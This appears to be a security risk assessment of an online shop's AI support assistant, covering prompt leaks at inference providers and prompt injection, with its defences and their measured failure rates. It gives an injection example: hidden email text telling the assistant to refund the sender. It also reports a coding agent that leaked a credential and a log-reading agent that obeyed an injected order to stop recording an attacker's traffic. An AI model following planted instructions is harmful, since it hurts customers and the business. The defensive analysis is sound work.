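The kettle refund took three requests, each containing the retrieved emails. If all of the shop's 2,000 daily conversations were like that, a provider that keeps its logs for 30 days would hold 180,000 prompts. According to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, providers may store prompts for days, months or indefinitely, for purposes that include training and monitoring for abuse.

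Many business customers therefore ask for zero data retention. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), from the news site anoni.net, explains that this means a company does not routinely store prompts and replies after processing a request. The provider still handles the whole conversation, because the customer's software must resend the earlier messages with each new one. TechTalks' *The silent data leak hidden inside encrypted reasoning traces* (2026) says some providers send a model's intermediate reasoning back to the customer in encrypted form, partly to avoid storing it.

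Zero retention is often a setting that the customer's software attaches to each request. It works only if every company that handles the request receives and obeys the setting, which the customer normally cannot observe.

### The Dragos experiment

HD Moore, who created the security-testing toolkit Metasploit and is chief research officer at the industrial security company Dragos, found a way to observe some of it. From July to November 2026, his team sent nearly two million requests to widely used AI services. Each contained canaries, which are unique fake secrets whose later use shows that someone has read them. The canaries included passwords, hostnames, web addresses and keys for the cloud service Amazon Web Services (AWS) (Cornelißen, 2026, in *Dragos*). The AWS keys worked, but only for empty accounts that Dragos was watching.

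Moore put each secret in only one request to one provider, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which relays an Ars Technica report. If anyone used a secret, the team could look up when it had sent that request and by which route. The results, published on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), include three breached providers, theft of prompts and zero-retention settings that companies ignored.

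*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of the three hosting providers knew about the intruders until Dragos told them, although the earliest breach began in mid-July. In the largest breach, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. Those requests contained a couple of hundred AWS keys, and the attackers tried some of them within hours. They looked for stored files and more passwords, tried to add their own users, and tried to switch on AI models in the accounts, perhaps to resell access to them. In total, the stolen keys appeared in tens of thousands of calls to AWS.

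The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before running a model on them, so Moore infers that the attackers were copying requests as the provider's systems received them. A promise of zero retention, even if kept, cannot prevent this kind of theft.

Cybernews reports that several resellers on a marketplace for model access could read and keep customers' prompts using the platform's standard logging. Moore concludes that some of these resellers passed prompts to people who later tried the credentials in them.

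Computers belonging to a Chinese AI laboratory visited the secret links in more than half of the requests sent to its models between July and October, and in about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or zero data retention. The marking clearly did not prevent the visits, though it probably did not attract them either, since the two sets of requests may have differed in other ways. In one case, someone in China opened a link 24 days after Dragos had sent it, and several other devices then opened it too, according to Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers*. Dragos also found that a link had ended up in a company's internal chat in China, which is hard to attribute to an automatic scanner.

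### Comparing routes to locate a leak

When someone uses a secret that was sent in a request, it reveals which route leaked, but several companies may have handled the request along that route. To narrow the search, Moore sent requests to the same model through different resellers, changing only the secret.

Suppose the shop sends a different fake password through each of three resellers, A, B and C. If strangers try only the password sent through A, the leak is probably at A or at a company that only A uses. If strangers try all three passwords, the leak is more likely at a company that all three resellers use, such as the one running the model.

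One request per reseller would not be enough, which is one reason to send prompts in very large numbers. If a thief tries only a tenth of the passwords they steal, a single request misses the theft 90% of the time. With 50 requests, the chance that the thief tries none of the passwords falls to 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, assuming the thief picks them independently.

The comparison also showed that some US hosting providers reselling the Chinese laboratory's models were passing requests on, because requests sent through them led to the same visits to secret links. A customer who had chosen an American company to keep data in the United States would have had no obvious sign of this.

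The team also mapped about 2,000 routes by studying error messages nested inside others and by watching which machines fetched images, according to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*. These methods presumably work because a failed request can carry back an error from a hidden company further along the route, and a machine must reveal its network address to download an image. Hundreds of the routes included a system that the team could not identify.

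### What the companies said

OpenRouter, a large router that offers many companies' models through one account, responded on 22 November. It said in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and notified all potentially affected customers. It also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some as a precaution. An endpoint is a provider's entry point for a particular model. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. The company is adapting Moore's method to run its own checks continuously.

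Three providers published explanations, and they had lost control of prompts in quite different ways.

Together AI said in a notice of 21 November that one of its AI coding agents had put a credential in a public code repository. The credential gave access to a private store of customers' prompts, which the company had collected as samples for testing software. Faisal's *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (2026) reports that most of the samples came from four days in June and July and that the stolen files included five of the researchers' decoys. Together AI's *Security event* (2026) says the affected prompts were a subset of those sent to its shared inference service. This confirmation of Moore's method is useful because it comes from the company that lost the data.

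Phala said an attacker had compromised a server that processed requests from OpenRouter for one DeepSeek model on 21 and 22 October, and possibly until 8 November. These dates overlap with the largest theft Moore saw, but that does not prove that Phala was the host involved. Novita said a routing error, not an intruder, had sent some requests for models made by the Chinese developer MiniMax to MiniMax's own service between 28 May and 11 November. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* reports that a fourth company, Atlas Cloud, voluntarily withdrew its models until it had completed security tests.

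OpenRouter removed three providers but had not named them by 1 December. ENTER.CO and IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商* identify them as Together AI, Phala and Novita, which may be wrong. OpenRouter links to announcements from those three companies but does not say that it removed them. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* also treats the announcements and the removals as separate.

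### What the experiment cannot establish

A canary reveals a theft only if somebody uses it. A thief who copied prompts just to read them, or who recognised the canary, would have left no trace, so three is a minimum. For the same reason, prompts may also have been stolen from providers whose canaries were never used.

A visit to a link is also weaker evidence than an attempt to log in with a stolen key. Software may open links to check them for malware or to fetch pages for a model, without anyone reading the prompt. A visit weeks later shows that somebody kept the link, but not whether the rest of the prompt was kept or whether a developer used it for training.

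Dragos says the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' prompts too, because the providers processed them alongside the bait. This is very plausible, but the experiment did not measure it. Every Dragos request contained a secret, so an attacker who searched the traffic for text that looked like a key would have kept all of the bait. That attacker could also have read prompts without secrets, such as a customer's complaint about a kettle, but might have ignored them.

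The experiment can show where a leak occurred but not what caused it. At Together AI, a coding agent had published a credential, which Moore could not have learned from the use of a password alone. The results also do not show what share of all AI providers leak, because the team tested only the services and routes it chose.

### Fireworks AI and Notion

AI chat transcripts from Notion, a note-taking and workplace app, leaked in November 2026 through a break-in at Fireworks AI, which runs open models for tens of thousands of customers. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* recounts the sequence of events, based on Notion's announcement.

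On the evening of 2 November, Fireworks told its partners that someone had gained unauthorised access. The developers initially believed that only synthetic test data was involved. Notion disconnected from Fireworks the next morning and deleted all its files there. On 6 November, Fireworks warned that real customer records might have leaked. The companies had a final list of the compromised data on 8 November, and Notion began telling affected customers the next day.

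Notion disconnected from Fireworks within a day, but the attackers already had copies of the transcripts. Notion had been using Fireworks to generate replies with open models and to classify users' questions for Insights, a feature that shows companies how their staff use AI. The stolen transcripts related to Insights. An assessor who asked only which company generates the assistant's replies could therefore miss the prompts sent out for usage statistics.

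Most of the stolen records had no author's name or workspace identifier, but they contained whatever users had typed, including any passwords and keys. Notion told affected users to replace these at the services that issued them, because deleting a transcript does not cancel a key inside it. Saved notes were apparently safe.

The leak affected less than 1% of Notion's workspaces. UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats*, citing TechCrunch, reports about 1% of users instead. The two figures measure different things because one workspace can have many users.

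Fireworks said the attacker had reached its development system through its cloud provider and had also taken customers' payment information and some datasets. It described the incident as misuse of internal credentials, which exposed the environment variables (settings that a program reads when it starts, often including keys) of a limited number of customer accounts. Fireworks thinks the attackers wanted to sell access to models. It had suffered another data leak in October.

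### A supplier that never saw a prompt

Attackers stole OpenAI customer data in November 2025 from Mixpanel, a company that records how people use websites. Knutsson's *Third-party breach exposes ChatGPT account details* reports that Mixpanel detected a phishing attack by text message on 8 November and that attackers exported OpenAI's data the next day. Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected dataset on 25 November. OpenAI then disclosed the breach and stopped using Mixpanel on its live services.

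The dataset held the names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers of people with accounts for OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI said no chats, requests, passwords or keys were involved, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Warns of Mixpanel Data Breach Impacting API Users*. The stolen details could still help a criminal write a convincing fake bill, because they include an organisation number that an outsider would not normally know.

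This could have happened to any website that uses an analytics company. The kitchen shop can avoid it by not sending names and email addresses to its analytics supplier, which can count visits without them. The shop cannot protect its prompts as simply, because the model has to read them.

### Choosing who sees the prompts

The shop has five main options, and it can combine several of them.

| Option | Main cost | Remaining risk |
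|---|---|---|
| Run an open model on its own machines | Hardware that costs money even when idle, staff to maintain it, and usually a weaker model | The shop's own mistakes, such as leaving the server open |
| Buy directly from one provider | Less choice of models and prices, and no automatic substitute during an outage | A breach at that provider or one of its suppliers |
| Use a router with fixed providers | Failed requests when the chosen providers are down, and possibly higher prices | A breach at the router or provider, or hidden forwarding |
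| Remove secrets before sending | Software to maintain, and worse answers if it removes something the model needed | Private information with no recognisable format |
| Use confidential computing | Fewer models to choose from, and more work to set up and verify | Flaws in the chip or the protected program, and copies made outside it |

Moore recommends self-hosting where possible, and otherwise dealing directly with a major provider. IT Brew's *Cyberattackers taking inventory of exposed LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 survey by two data software companies, in which 56% of 800 data leaders were experimenting with self-hosting. Self-hosting would suit the shop's email sorting better than its support assistant, since a small model can often sort emails well enough. If the shop rents the machine, the cloud company may still be able to access the data.

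With a direct contract, the prompts pass through fewer companies, but Notion's transcripts leaked from a provider that Notion had chosen. The shop should therefore ask a direct provider about its suppliers, its test samples and how quickly it reports a breach.

If the shop uses a router, it should name the acceptable providers instead of taking whichever is cheapest or free. Suppose five providers offer the model and an intruder is copying requests at one of them. If the router picks a provider at random for each request, the intruder sees at least part of about 49% of three-request conversations (1 − (4/5)^3). If the shop picks one provider at random and stays with it, there is a 20% chance that the intruder sees everything. A shop that investigates the providers first should do better than a random choice.

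Removing secrets from prompts helps with every option. The shop can filter prompts in the gateway as it filters saved messages, replacing card numbers and keys with placeholders. This would have removed most of Moore's AWS keys, but it is just as poor at catching private details in ordinary sentences. The application can also send less, for example by including the two emails about this kettle and leaving out the other eight the search found.

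Confidential computing is meant to let a company run a program without being able to see the data it processes. The processor encrypts the program's memory with a key that stays in the chip, so the machine's administrators cannot read it. Before sending a prompt, the shop's software requests a signed statement from the chip identifying the running program and checks that it is the approved one. The software then encrypts the prompt so that only that program can decrypt it. This protection fails if the prompt first goes to a router that decrypts it in the usual way, or if the approved program itself writes prompts to a log.

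Whichever option the shop chooses, it can run a small version of Moore's experiment. The assessor creates a fake credential for each route, puts it in a made-up customer's message and sets an alert for its use. The credentials must not open anything real. If an alert goes off, the shop should stop using that route and replace any real secrets it has sent there. Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026) have developed a similar idea for files, hiding identifiers in realistic documents because organisations can see little of what happens to their text once it reaches a model service.

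This report grades the risk from companies that read the prompts as altered. The ordinary measures for suppliers, such as contracts, security reviews and sending less data, are necessary and would have limited the damage in most of these cases. They don't remove the risk, because an outside model has to read a prompt to answer it, and the shop cannot predict what its customers will write. If a smaller model can do the job, running it in-house removes the outside inference company and leaves the inherited risks of running a server. The grade may need revising if confidential computing becomes a routine choice for the best models and withstands attack.

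## Outside text that gives the model instructions

Strangers can write part of the shop's prompts, which outside companies can also read. Suppose Carl, who once bought a whisk from the shop, emails the support address with a question about cracked kettles. He adds a paragraph below the question in white text on a white background, so staff who open the email see only the question. The hidden paragraph is addressed to AI assistants and claims that a new shop policy requires them to refund Carl's whisk before they answer anyone's question about kettles.

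The next day Anna asks the assistant about her own cracked kettle. The search finds Carl's email because it is about the same problem. The application adds all of the email's text to the context, including the white text, because extracting the text discards its colour. The model may then output a call to the refund tool with Carl's order number. If the tool's code doesn't check whose order it is, Carl gets his money back and Anna probably never notices.

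This is indirect prompt injection, because the text came from an email, not from the user. In direct prompt injection, the user types the text. For example, Anna might write that she is the shop's manager and that the $50 limit does not apply today. If the limit exists only in the developers' instructions, the model might request a $200 refund.

Jailbreaking is a user's attempt to get output that the model's provider forbids, such as directions for making a weapon. The same tricks often work for prompt injection, but the victims differ. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) associates jailbreaks with content that could harm the public, and prompt injection with harm to particular users, such as leaked data or deleted files.

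A filter for forbidden content won't stop Carl, because his paragraph contains nothing forbidden. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request to transfer fifty dollars to a numbered account, which is harmless if the account's owner types it but an attack if it is hidden in a document. The paper adds that injection can happen by accident, when a model acts on instructions that a document's author wrote for human readers.

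### Why the database fix does not carry over

Carl's email resembles SQL injection. Parameterised queries stop SQL injection completely, so an assessor may reasonably ask for an equivalent defence here. The table shows how one request passes through each system.

| Step | Database with a parameterised query | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| The developer writes the command | The database receives SQL with a placeholder and works out what to do | The instructions become the first tokens of the context |
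| Outside text arrives | It travels separately, as a value for the placeholder | The application adds it to the same sequence of tokens |
| The system runs | The database carries out the command and compares the value with stored names | The model calculates each new token from all the tokens before it |
| The outside text is hostile | The database finds no customer with that name | The text changes which tokens are likely, and a refund request may become the likeliest |

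The database settles what counts as a command before it receives any outside text. A model never reaches such a point.

David C, writing for the NCSC, contrasts SQL, where an instruction is something the database engine does, with a model, where "there is only ever 'next token'". Because of this difference, he thinks it very possible that developers will never fully stop prompt injection, and he calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Current defences, in his view, try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. He warns that companies now adding models to most of their applications may suffer a similar wave of breaches.

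### What comes from the architecture and what from training

The model's architecture supports part of this conclusion. Any token in the context can influence the tokens that follow, and nobody can test every email a stranger might write. The shop therefore cannot guarantee that its model will ignore Carl's instructions, although it can guarantee this for its database. Providers put special marker tokens around each party's text, and an application can strip imitations of these markers from an email, so the model gets some evidence of who wrote what. But it learned how to use that evidence from training examples, and an email unlike any of them may mislead it.

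How often attackers succeed depends heavily on training. Anthropic published a system card (a report on a new model's tests) for its model Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. In one of the coding tests, attacks succeeded in 17.44% of attempts against the previous model, Opus 4.8, and in 0.41% against Opus 5. Both models presumably produce one token at a time, so token prediction alone probably doesn't determine whether an attack succeeds. A well-trained model could predict that a good assistant ignores Carl's paragraph.

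Giving a model separate channels for instructions and data would not remove all of the difficulty, because the assistant's job includes acting on customers' requests. Unlike a customer's name in a database, a customer's email often contains a request that the shop wants the assistant to act on, such as a request for a refund. Separate channels would identify the email as a customer's, but the model would still have to determine which of the customer's requests to fulfil.

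David C's claim that nobody can currently rule out prompt injection is therefore well supported. His further claim that this may never change is a forecast, and he presents it that way.

### Testing defences against an attacker who adapts

Researchers have tried to compensate for the missing boundary by marking outside text, training models to rank instructions, and detecting attacks before the model reads them. Many of these defences did very well when their inventors tested them. Nasr and colleagues, of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, thought the tests were too easy. The inventors usually tried a fixed list of old attacks or a general-purpose attack program not adapted to the defence, whereas a real attacker can study the defence and change tactics.

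The team attacked twelve published defences, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injection. Each attack repeatedly proposed texts, ran them against the defended system, scored the results, and revised the most promising attempts. In the search attack, one language model rewrote the texts and another scored them from 1 to 10, for up to 800 attempts per scenario. Another attack used reinforcement learning to train a model, rewarding it for texts that got closer to the attacker's goal. Over 500 people also competed to break the defences for $20,000 in prizes.

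The reported success rates of attacks against most of the twelve defences were originally near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The table shows results for two 2025 models on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks for agents. The fixed attack uses a single standard text. The adaptive columns count a scenario as broken if the search found at least one text that worked.

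| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Ordinary tasks Gemini completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks outside text) | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request after the outside text) | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
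| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON (runs the model twice) | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a researcher who used it to test a worthless defence on that model would have measured an attack success rate of 0% and might have credited the defence.

The human competitors collectively broke every challenge they were given. The search attack tried 29 of the same scenarios and broke 69% of them. This comparison favors the humans because hundreds of people could attempt each scenario. The best individual who attempted all 29 broke 75%.

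Carl would find it harder than these attackers did, because he can see only whether a refund arrives. The search attack used the detectors' confidence scores, and the competitors could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. But Carl is also a customer, so he can practise in the support chat. If he guesses which model the shop uses, he can also buy access to it and practise in private.

### Marking outside text

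Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues developed at Microsoft, comes in three forms. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the outside text, and the developers instruct the model to obey nothing between the symbols. Datamarking replaces every space in the outside text with an unusual character, so the whole text is marked. Encoding rewrites the text in a code such as base64, which a capable model can read directly.

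Researchers tested several defences on 1,000 documents containing variations of one simple attack, which told the model to forget its task and reply with a keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without a defence, the attack worked about 60% of the time. Telling the model to ignore instructions in the document made almost no difference, delimiting halved the rate, and datamarking reduced it to 3.1%. Encoding reduced it to zero, but GPT-3.5 Turbo decoded the text badly and so made many more mistakes in its ordinary work. GPT-4 handled encoded text well.

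Hines and colleagues considered delimiting weak because an attacker who learns the closing symbol can type it and continue as if outside the marked text. SQL injection works the same way, with a closing quotation mark. Datamarking resists this attack better, particularly if the application first removes the marking character from incoming text.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives a less favorable explanation of why marking helps. Its version inserts a marker every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. According to the paper, this worked mainly by breaking an attack's trigger phrases into unfamiliar tokens, which made the model less likely to act on them. If so, marking may do more to protect against familiar wording than to help the model recognize whose text it is reading.

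This would fit the results in the table. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the adaptive search broke 99% of scenarios with marking and 100% without it. Marking seems to have helped GPT-5 Mini, though the search results varied a lot from run to run. In the human competition, a larger share of submissions succeeded with marking than without it on four of six models. That comparison used only one task, and different people may have attempted each version, so it is weak evidence that marking does harm. Marking costs the shop very little and makes attacks like Carl's first less likely to work, so it is worth using.

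### Training the model to rank instructions

A developer can also train the model to follow the application's instructions over the user's, and the user's over anything in a document. The developer collects examples in which a document contains a planted instruction and rewards the model for carrying on with the user's task.

In tests reported for Meta SecAlign, a version of the Llama model with this kind of training, the standard AgentDojo attack succeeded 2% of the time. Nasr and colleagues' search attack succeeded in 96% of scenarios. StruQ, an earlier method, failed in every case they tried, often because the attacking text imitated the system's own instructions. They point out that training image-recognition models on a fixed collection of attacks also gave little protection. Training helped those models only when the attacks kept improving as the model did.

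Training a model on a larger collection of attacks can even produce a weaker defence. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers in Canada, China and Sweden. Two attack programs found 7,132 and 4,282 working attacks on the small model Qwen3-4B, and the team retrained a copy of the model on each set. In the worst of three new attacks, the copy trained on the larger set was hijacked in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy. The 40 tasks were a small sample of known weak spots, but the copy trained on the larger set did worse in three of the four comparisons.

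The researchers think the programs kept rewording a few tricks, such as telling the agent that it had already finished the user's task. Their system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack program for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check that each action serves the user's request before taking it. Ready-made attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, while attackers who could revise their text about 250 times exploited up to 10% of the same 40 weak spots. Qwen3-4B completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before, so its resistance to attacks did not come from refusing to work.

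### Detecting attacks

A detector is usually a small, separate model that reads each document before the main model does and estimates how likely the document is to contain an attack. If the estimate is high enough, the application discards the document. Developers train the detector on harmless texts and known injections. Detectors are appealing in large part because the shop can add one without changing its main model.

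The simplest detector is a list of forbidden phrases. David C advises against relying on one, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Trained detectors handle some rewording, but Nasr and colleagues found that many successful attacks looked like ordinary office notes. A note might say that company policy requires staff to log each calendar change by deleting a temporary file. Whether that is an attack depends on whether the company has such a policy, and the detector doesn't have that information.

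Making the detector stricter causes false alarms. With Protect AI or PIGuard switched on, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of ordinary tasks instead of 74%. PromptGuard barely affected ordinary work in that test, but it discards the whole of any document it flags. In the experiment with Qwen3-4B, PromptGuard blocked one attack slightly better than PIPETTE did, but the agent finished the user's task only 16% of the time, according to Help Net Security. In the shop example, Anna would be protected from Carl's email but might not get an answer about her kettle.

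MELON checks the model's tool calls rather than the wording of outside text. It runs the model once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tools' results. If both runs call the same tool, the outside text probably caused the call. An attacker who knows this can write text that makes the model act differently when it is asked to summarise. The search attack succeeded in 95% of scenarios on one model when it used this knowledge.

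Detectors can still help when a model is well trained. Anthropic checks tool results with "probes" that flag likely injections before the model acts on them. In a coding test against Opus 5 with extended thinking (reasoning before answering), the probes reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 0.56% to 0.18%. The number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded fell from 13 to 4 out of 40.

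### Success rates in 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a large public competition that tested 13 leading models against indirect prompt injection. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts in 41 scenarios and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

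These rates include every attempt by a beginner, so a skilled attacker should do better. In a separate benchmark by Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition, a single "very strong" attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. That is nine times the model's rate in the competition.

A newer benchmark draws on Gray Swan's competitions and uses 1,130 attacks that worked on several models. Gray Swan built it with AI developers and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic reports that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran this comparison and has an interest in the result. The attacks were also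 fixed in advance, so the figures may understate how often an attacker who adapts could succeed.

OpenAI's own tests rank its models differently. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives results from an August 2026 update. Indirect attacks succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, so Luna was the safest of the three. In Anthropic's comparison, Luna was the weakest, at 43.9% after 15 attempts. A shop that relied on one test could easily choose the wrong model. Direct attacks succeeded against Sol only about 0.05% of the time, so a low rate for direct injection is little evidence that a model can resist attacks through emails and web pages.

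An attack's chance of success also depends on the kind of task. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model controlled a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

The most encouraging result is for web browsing. Professional testers attacked Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, making ten attempts in each. They succeeded in 11 scenarios when the model ran with extended thinking and without safeguards. They succeeded in none when it ran with the probes and a second program that blocks dangerous tool calls. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts this with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

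Zero out of 129 is a good result, but the true rate could still be above zero. If attackers could break 2.3% of all such scenarios, a random sample of 129 would still contain no breakable ones about 5% of the time (0.977^129). The result also applies to Anthropic's own product with its strongest safeguards, and a shop that connects the same model to its own tools doesn't automatically get the same protection.

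### One success in a hundred attempts

Willison calls a filter that stops 99% of attacks effectively worthless in security, because the attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. If each email the attacker sends independently has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 100 works is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With a 0.2% chance per email, it is still about 18%. Repeated attempts don't help against a parameterised query, because each one has no chance of working.

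The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of whether other attempts succeeded. The next table compares its predictions with measurements from the tests above.

| Test | One attempt | After repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 | 38% after 10, 99% after 100 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
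| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 scenarios after 200 | 27 of 40 scenarios |
| Opus 5, graphical interface | 0.54% | 1 of 14 scenarios after 200 | 9 of 14 scenarios |

The prediction is too high every time because successes cluster. In the last row, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, an average of 0.54%, but all the successes were in the same scenario. Attackers succeeded in roughly 7.5% of attempts there and never in the other 13 scenarios, so the average doesn't describe either situation well.

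A simpler case shows why clustering has this effect. Suppose half of all shops are vulnerable to 2% of Carl's emails and the other half to none. The average is still 1%, but after 100 emails to a shop chosen at random, his chance of success is about 43%, not 63%. Resending an email also adds less to his chance than sending a new one, because a model that ignored it once will probably ignore it again.

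An attacker who learns from each failure can improve the chance of success over repeated attempts. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacking model did badly at first, found a few texts that partly worked, and then improved rapidly. An attacker can also put one text on a web page and wait for thousands of agents to read it. If many companies use the same model with similar settings, that text may work on most of them or on none, so one success could affect many companies at once.

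The shop can reduce the number of attempts an attacker gets. David C suggests watching for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. If the refund tool rejects three requests for orders that don't belong to the customer in the chat, someone should read the emails that were in the model's context.

### Planted instructions outside the laboratory

Instructions planted for AI systems are already on the web, though most are crude. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched pages at 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, a public web archive, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of such instructions. After discarding tutorials and news articles, they were left with about 12,000 planted instructions on 285 of 24.8 million hosts, or one host in 87,000. They found more through two other search services,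 for a total of 15,387.

Site operators themselves planted about 80% of the instructions found in Common Crawl. The most common kind told the model to return random numbers, probably to spoil the output of automated copying. Others were meant to protect content, identify AI visitors or improve someone's reputation. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display. Most cases (95%) came from 54 templates.

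The researchers then had 13 models summarise pages containing these instructions. Smaller models followed the instructions in up to 8% of trials when they received plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure, such as the tags that distinguish a comment from a paragraph. The shop can likewise keep the structure of the web pages and emails it retrieves.

Google also searched Common Crawl and found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and a small number of malicious instructions, including some to steal data or delete files. Malicious instructions increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google saw little sign of the advanced methods that researchers have published. Neither search is likely to catch the best attacks, because both began with known phrases, and the office-style notes that got past Nasr and colleagues' detectors contain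 none. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and all private email, including the shop's support mailbox.

Criminals have nevertheless begun to use the technique. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler. One site posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. The attackers pushed both sites up the search results to make agents more likely to find them. The magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that Forcepoint, another security company, found ten instructions aimed at fraud, data destruction or the theft of keys on live sites.

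Finding a planted instruction shows that someone attempted an attack, but not that it succeeded. Adrien Merveille, a technical director at the security company Check Point, gives one account of a successful attack in Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*. A company used agents to read its security logs and detect intrusions. Attackers wrote an instruction in a free-text field of their web requests, telling the agent to stop recording traffic from their address for ten minutes, and it did. Merveille doesn't name the company, so nobody else can check the account, but the method is plausible. An assessor can look for agents that read logs, because logs contain a lot of text written by strangers.

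### Grading prompt injection

This report classifies prompt injection as a new threat because nobody has found an equivalent of the parameterised query for a model. Marking outside text, training the model and detecting injections all make attacks less likely to succeed, but none guarantees that every attack will fail.

The browsing result shows a real improvement, and an attack that worked in 2025 may well fail today. But this isn't enough to show that the grade is out of date, because a test can show only that the testers didn't find a way in, and the shop also needs to know about attackers who haven't tried yet. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says a company can't solve this problem once and move on.

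David C advises that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. The kitchen shop can probably tolerate losing $50 to Carl now and then, as it already tolerates some dishonest refund claims from people who write to its staff. The shop should be much less willing to let the assistant search a mailbox full of other customers' emails while answering a stranger.

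## Limits on what a misled model can do

Some injected instructions will get past every defence, so the assessor also needs to know how much harm the assistant could do if it followed one. David C describes the worst case as what would happen if the attacker had direct access to the assistant's tools. The assessor can therefore ignore the wording of attacks and look only at the tools.

For each tool, the assessor lists the data the tool reads, the changes it can make, whose permissions it uses, and the worst that could happen if an attacker misled the model. The list also includes the search and the chat page, although the model doesn't call either as a tool, because the search determines what data a misled model could reveal and data can leak through the page.

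| Part | Data it reads | Changes it can make | Whose permissions | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Help pages and every customer's emails | None | The shop's | One customer's reply contains other customers' emails |
| Order lookup | Any order | None | The shop's | One customer's reply contains strangers' addresses and purchases |
| Refund | The order and its payment | Pays out up to $50 | The shop's | A refund on every recent order |
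| Reply on the page | Everything in the context | What the customer's browser displays and fetches | The customer's | A script acts on the customer's account, or the browser sends the context to a stranger |

These results assume that the tools' code doesn't check whose order it is. If the shop takes 300 orders a day and accepts returns for 30 days, 9,000 orders could be refunded, and the shop could lose up to $450,000, though Carl would receive very little of it. If the refund tool accepts only the logged-in customer's orders, the loss falls to $50 for each order that customer has placed. If the $50 limit exists only in the developers' instructions, the assessor should use the full price of the orders instead of $50.

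### Too many functions, permissions and decisions

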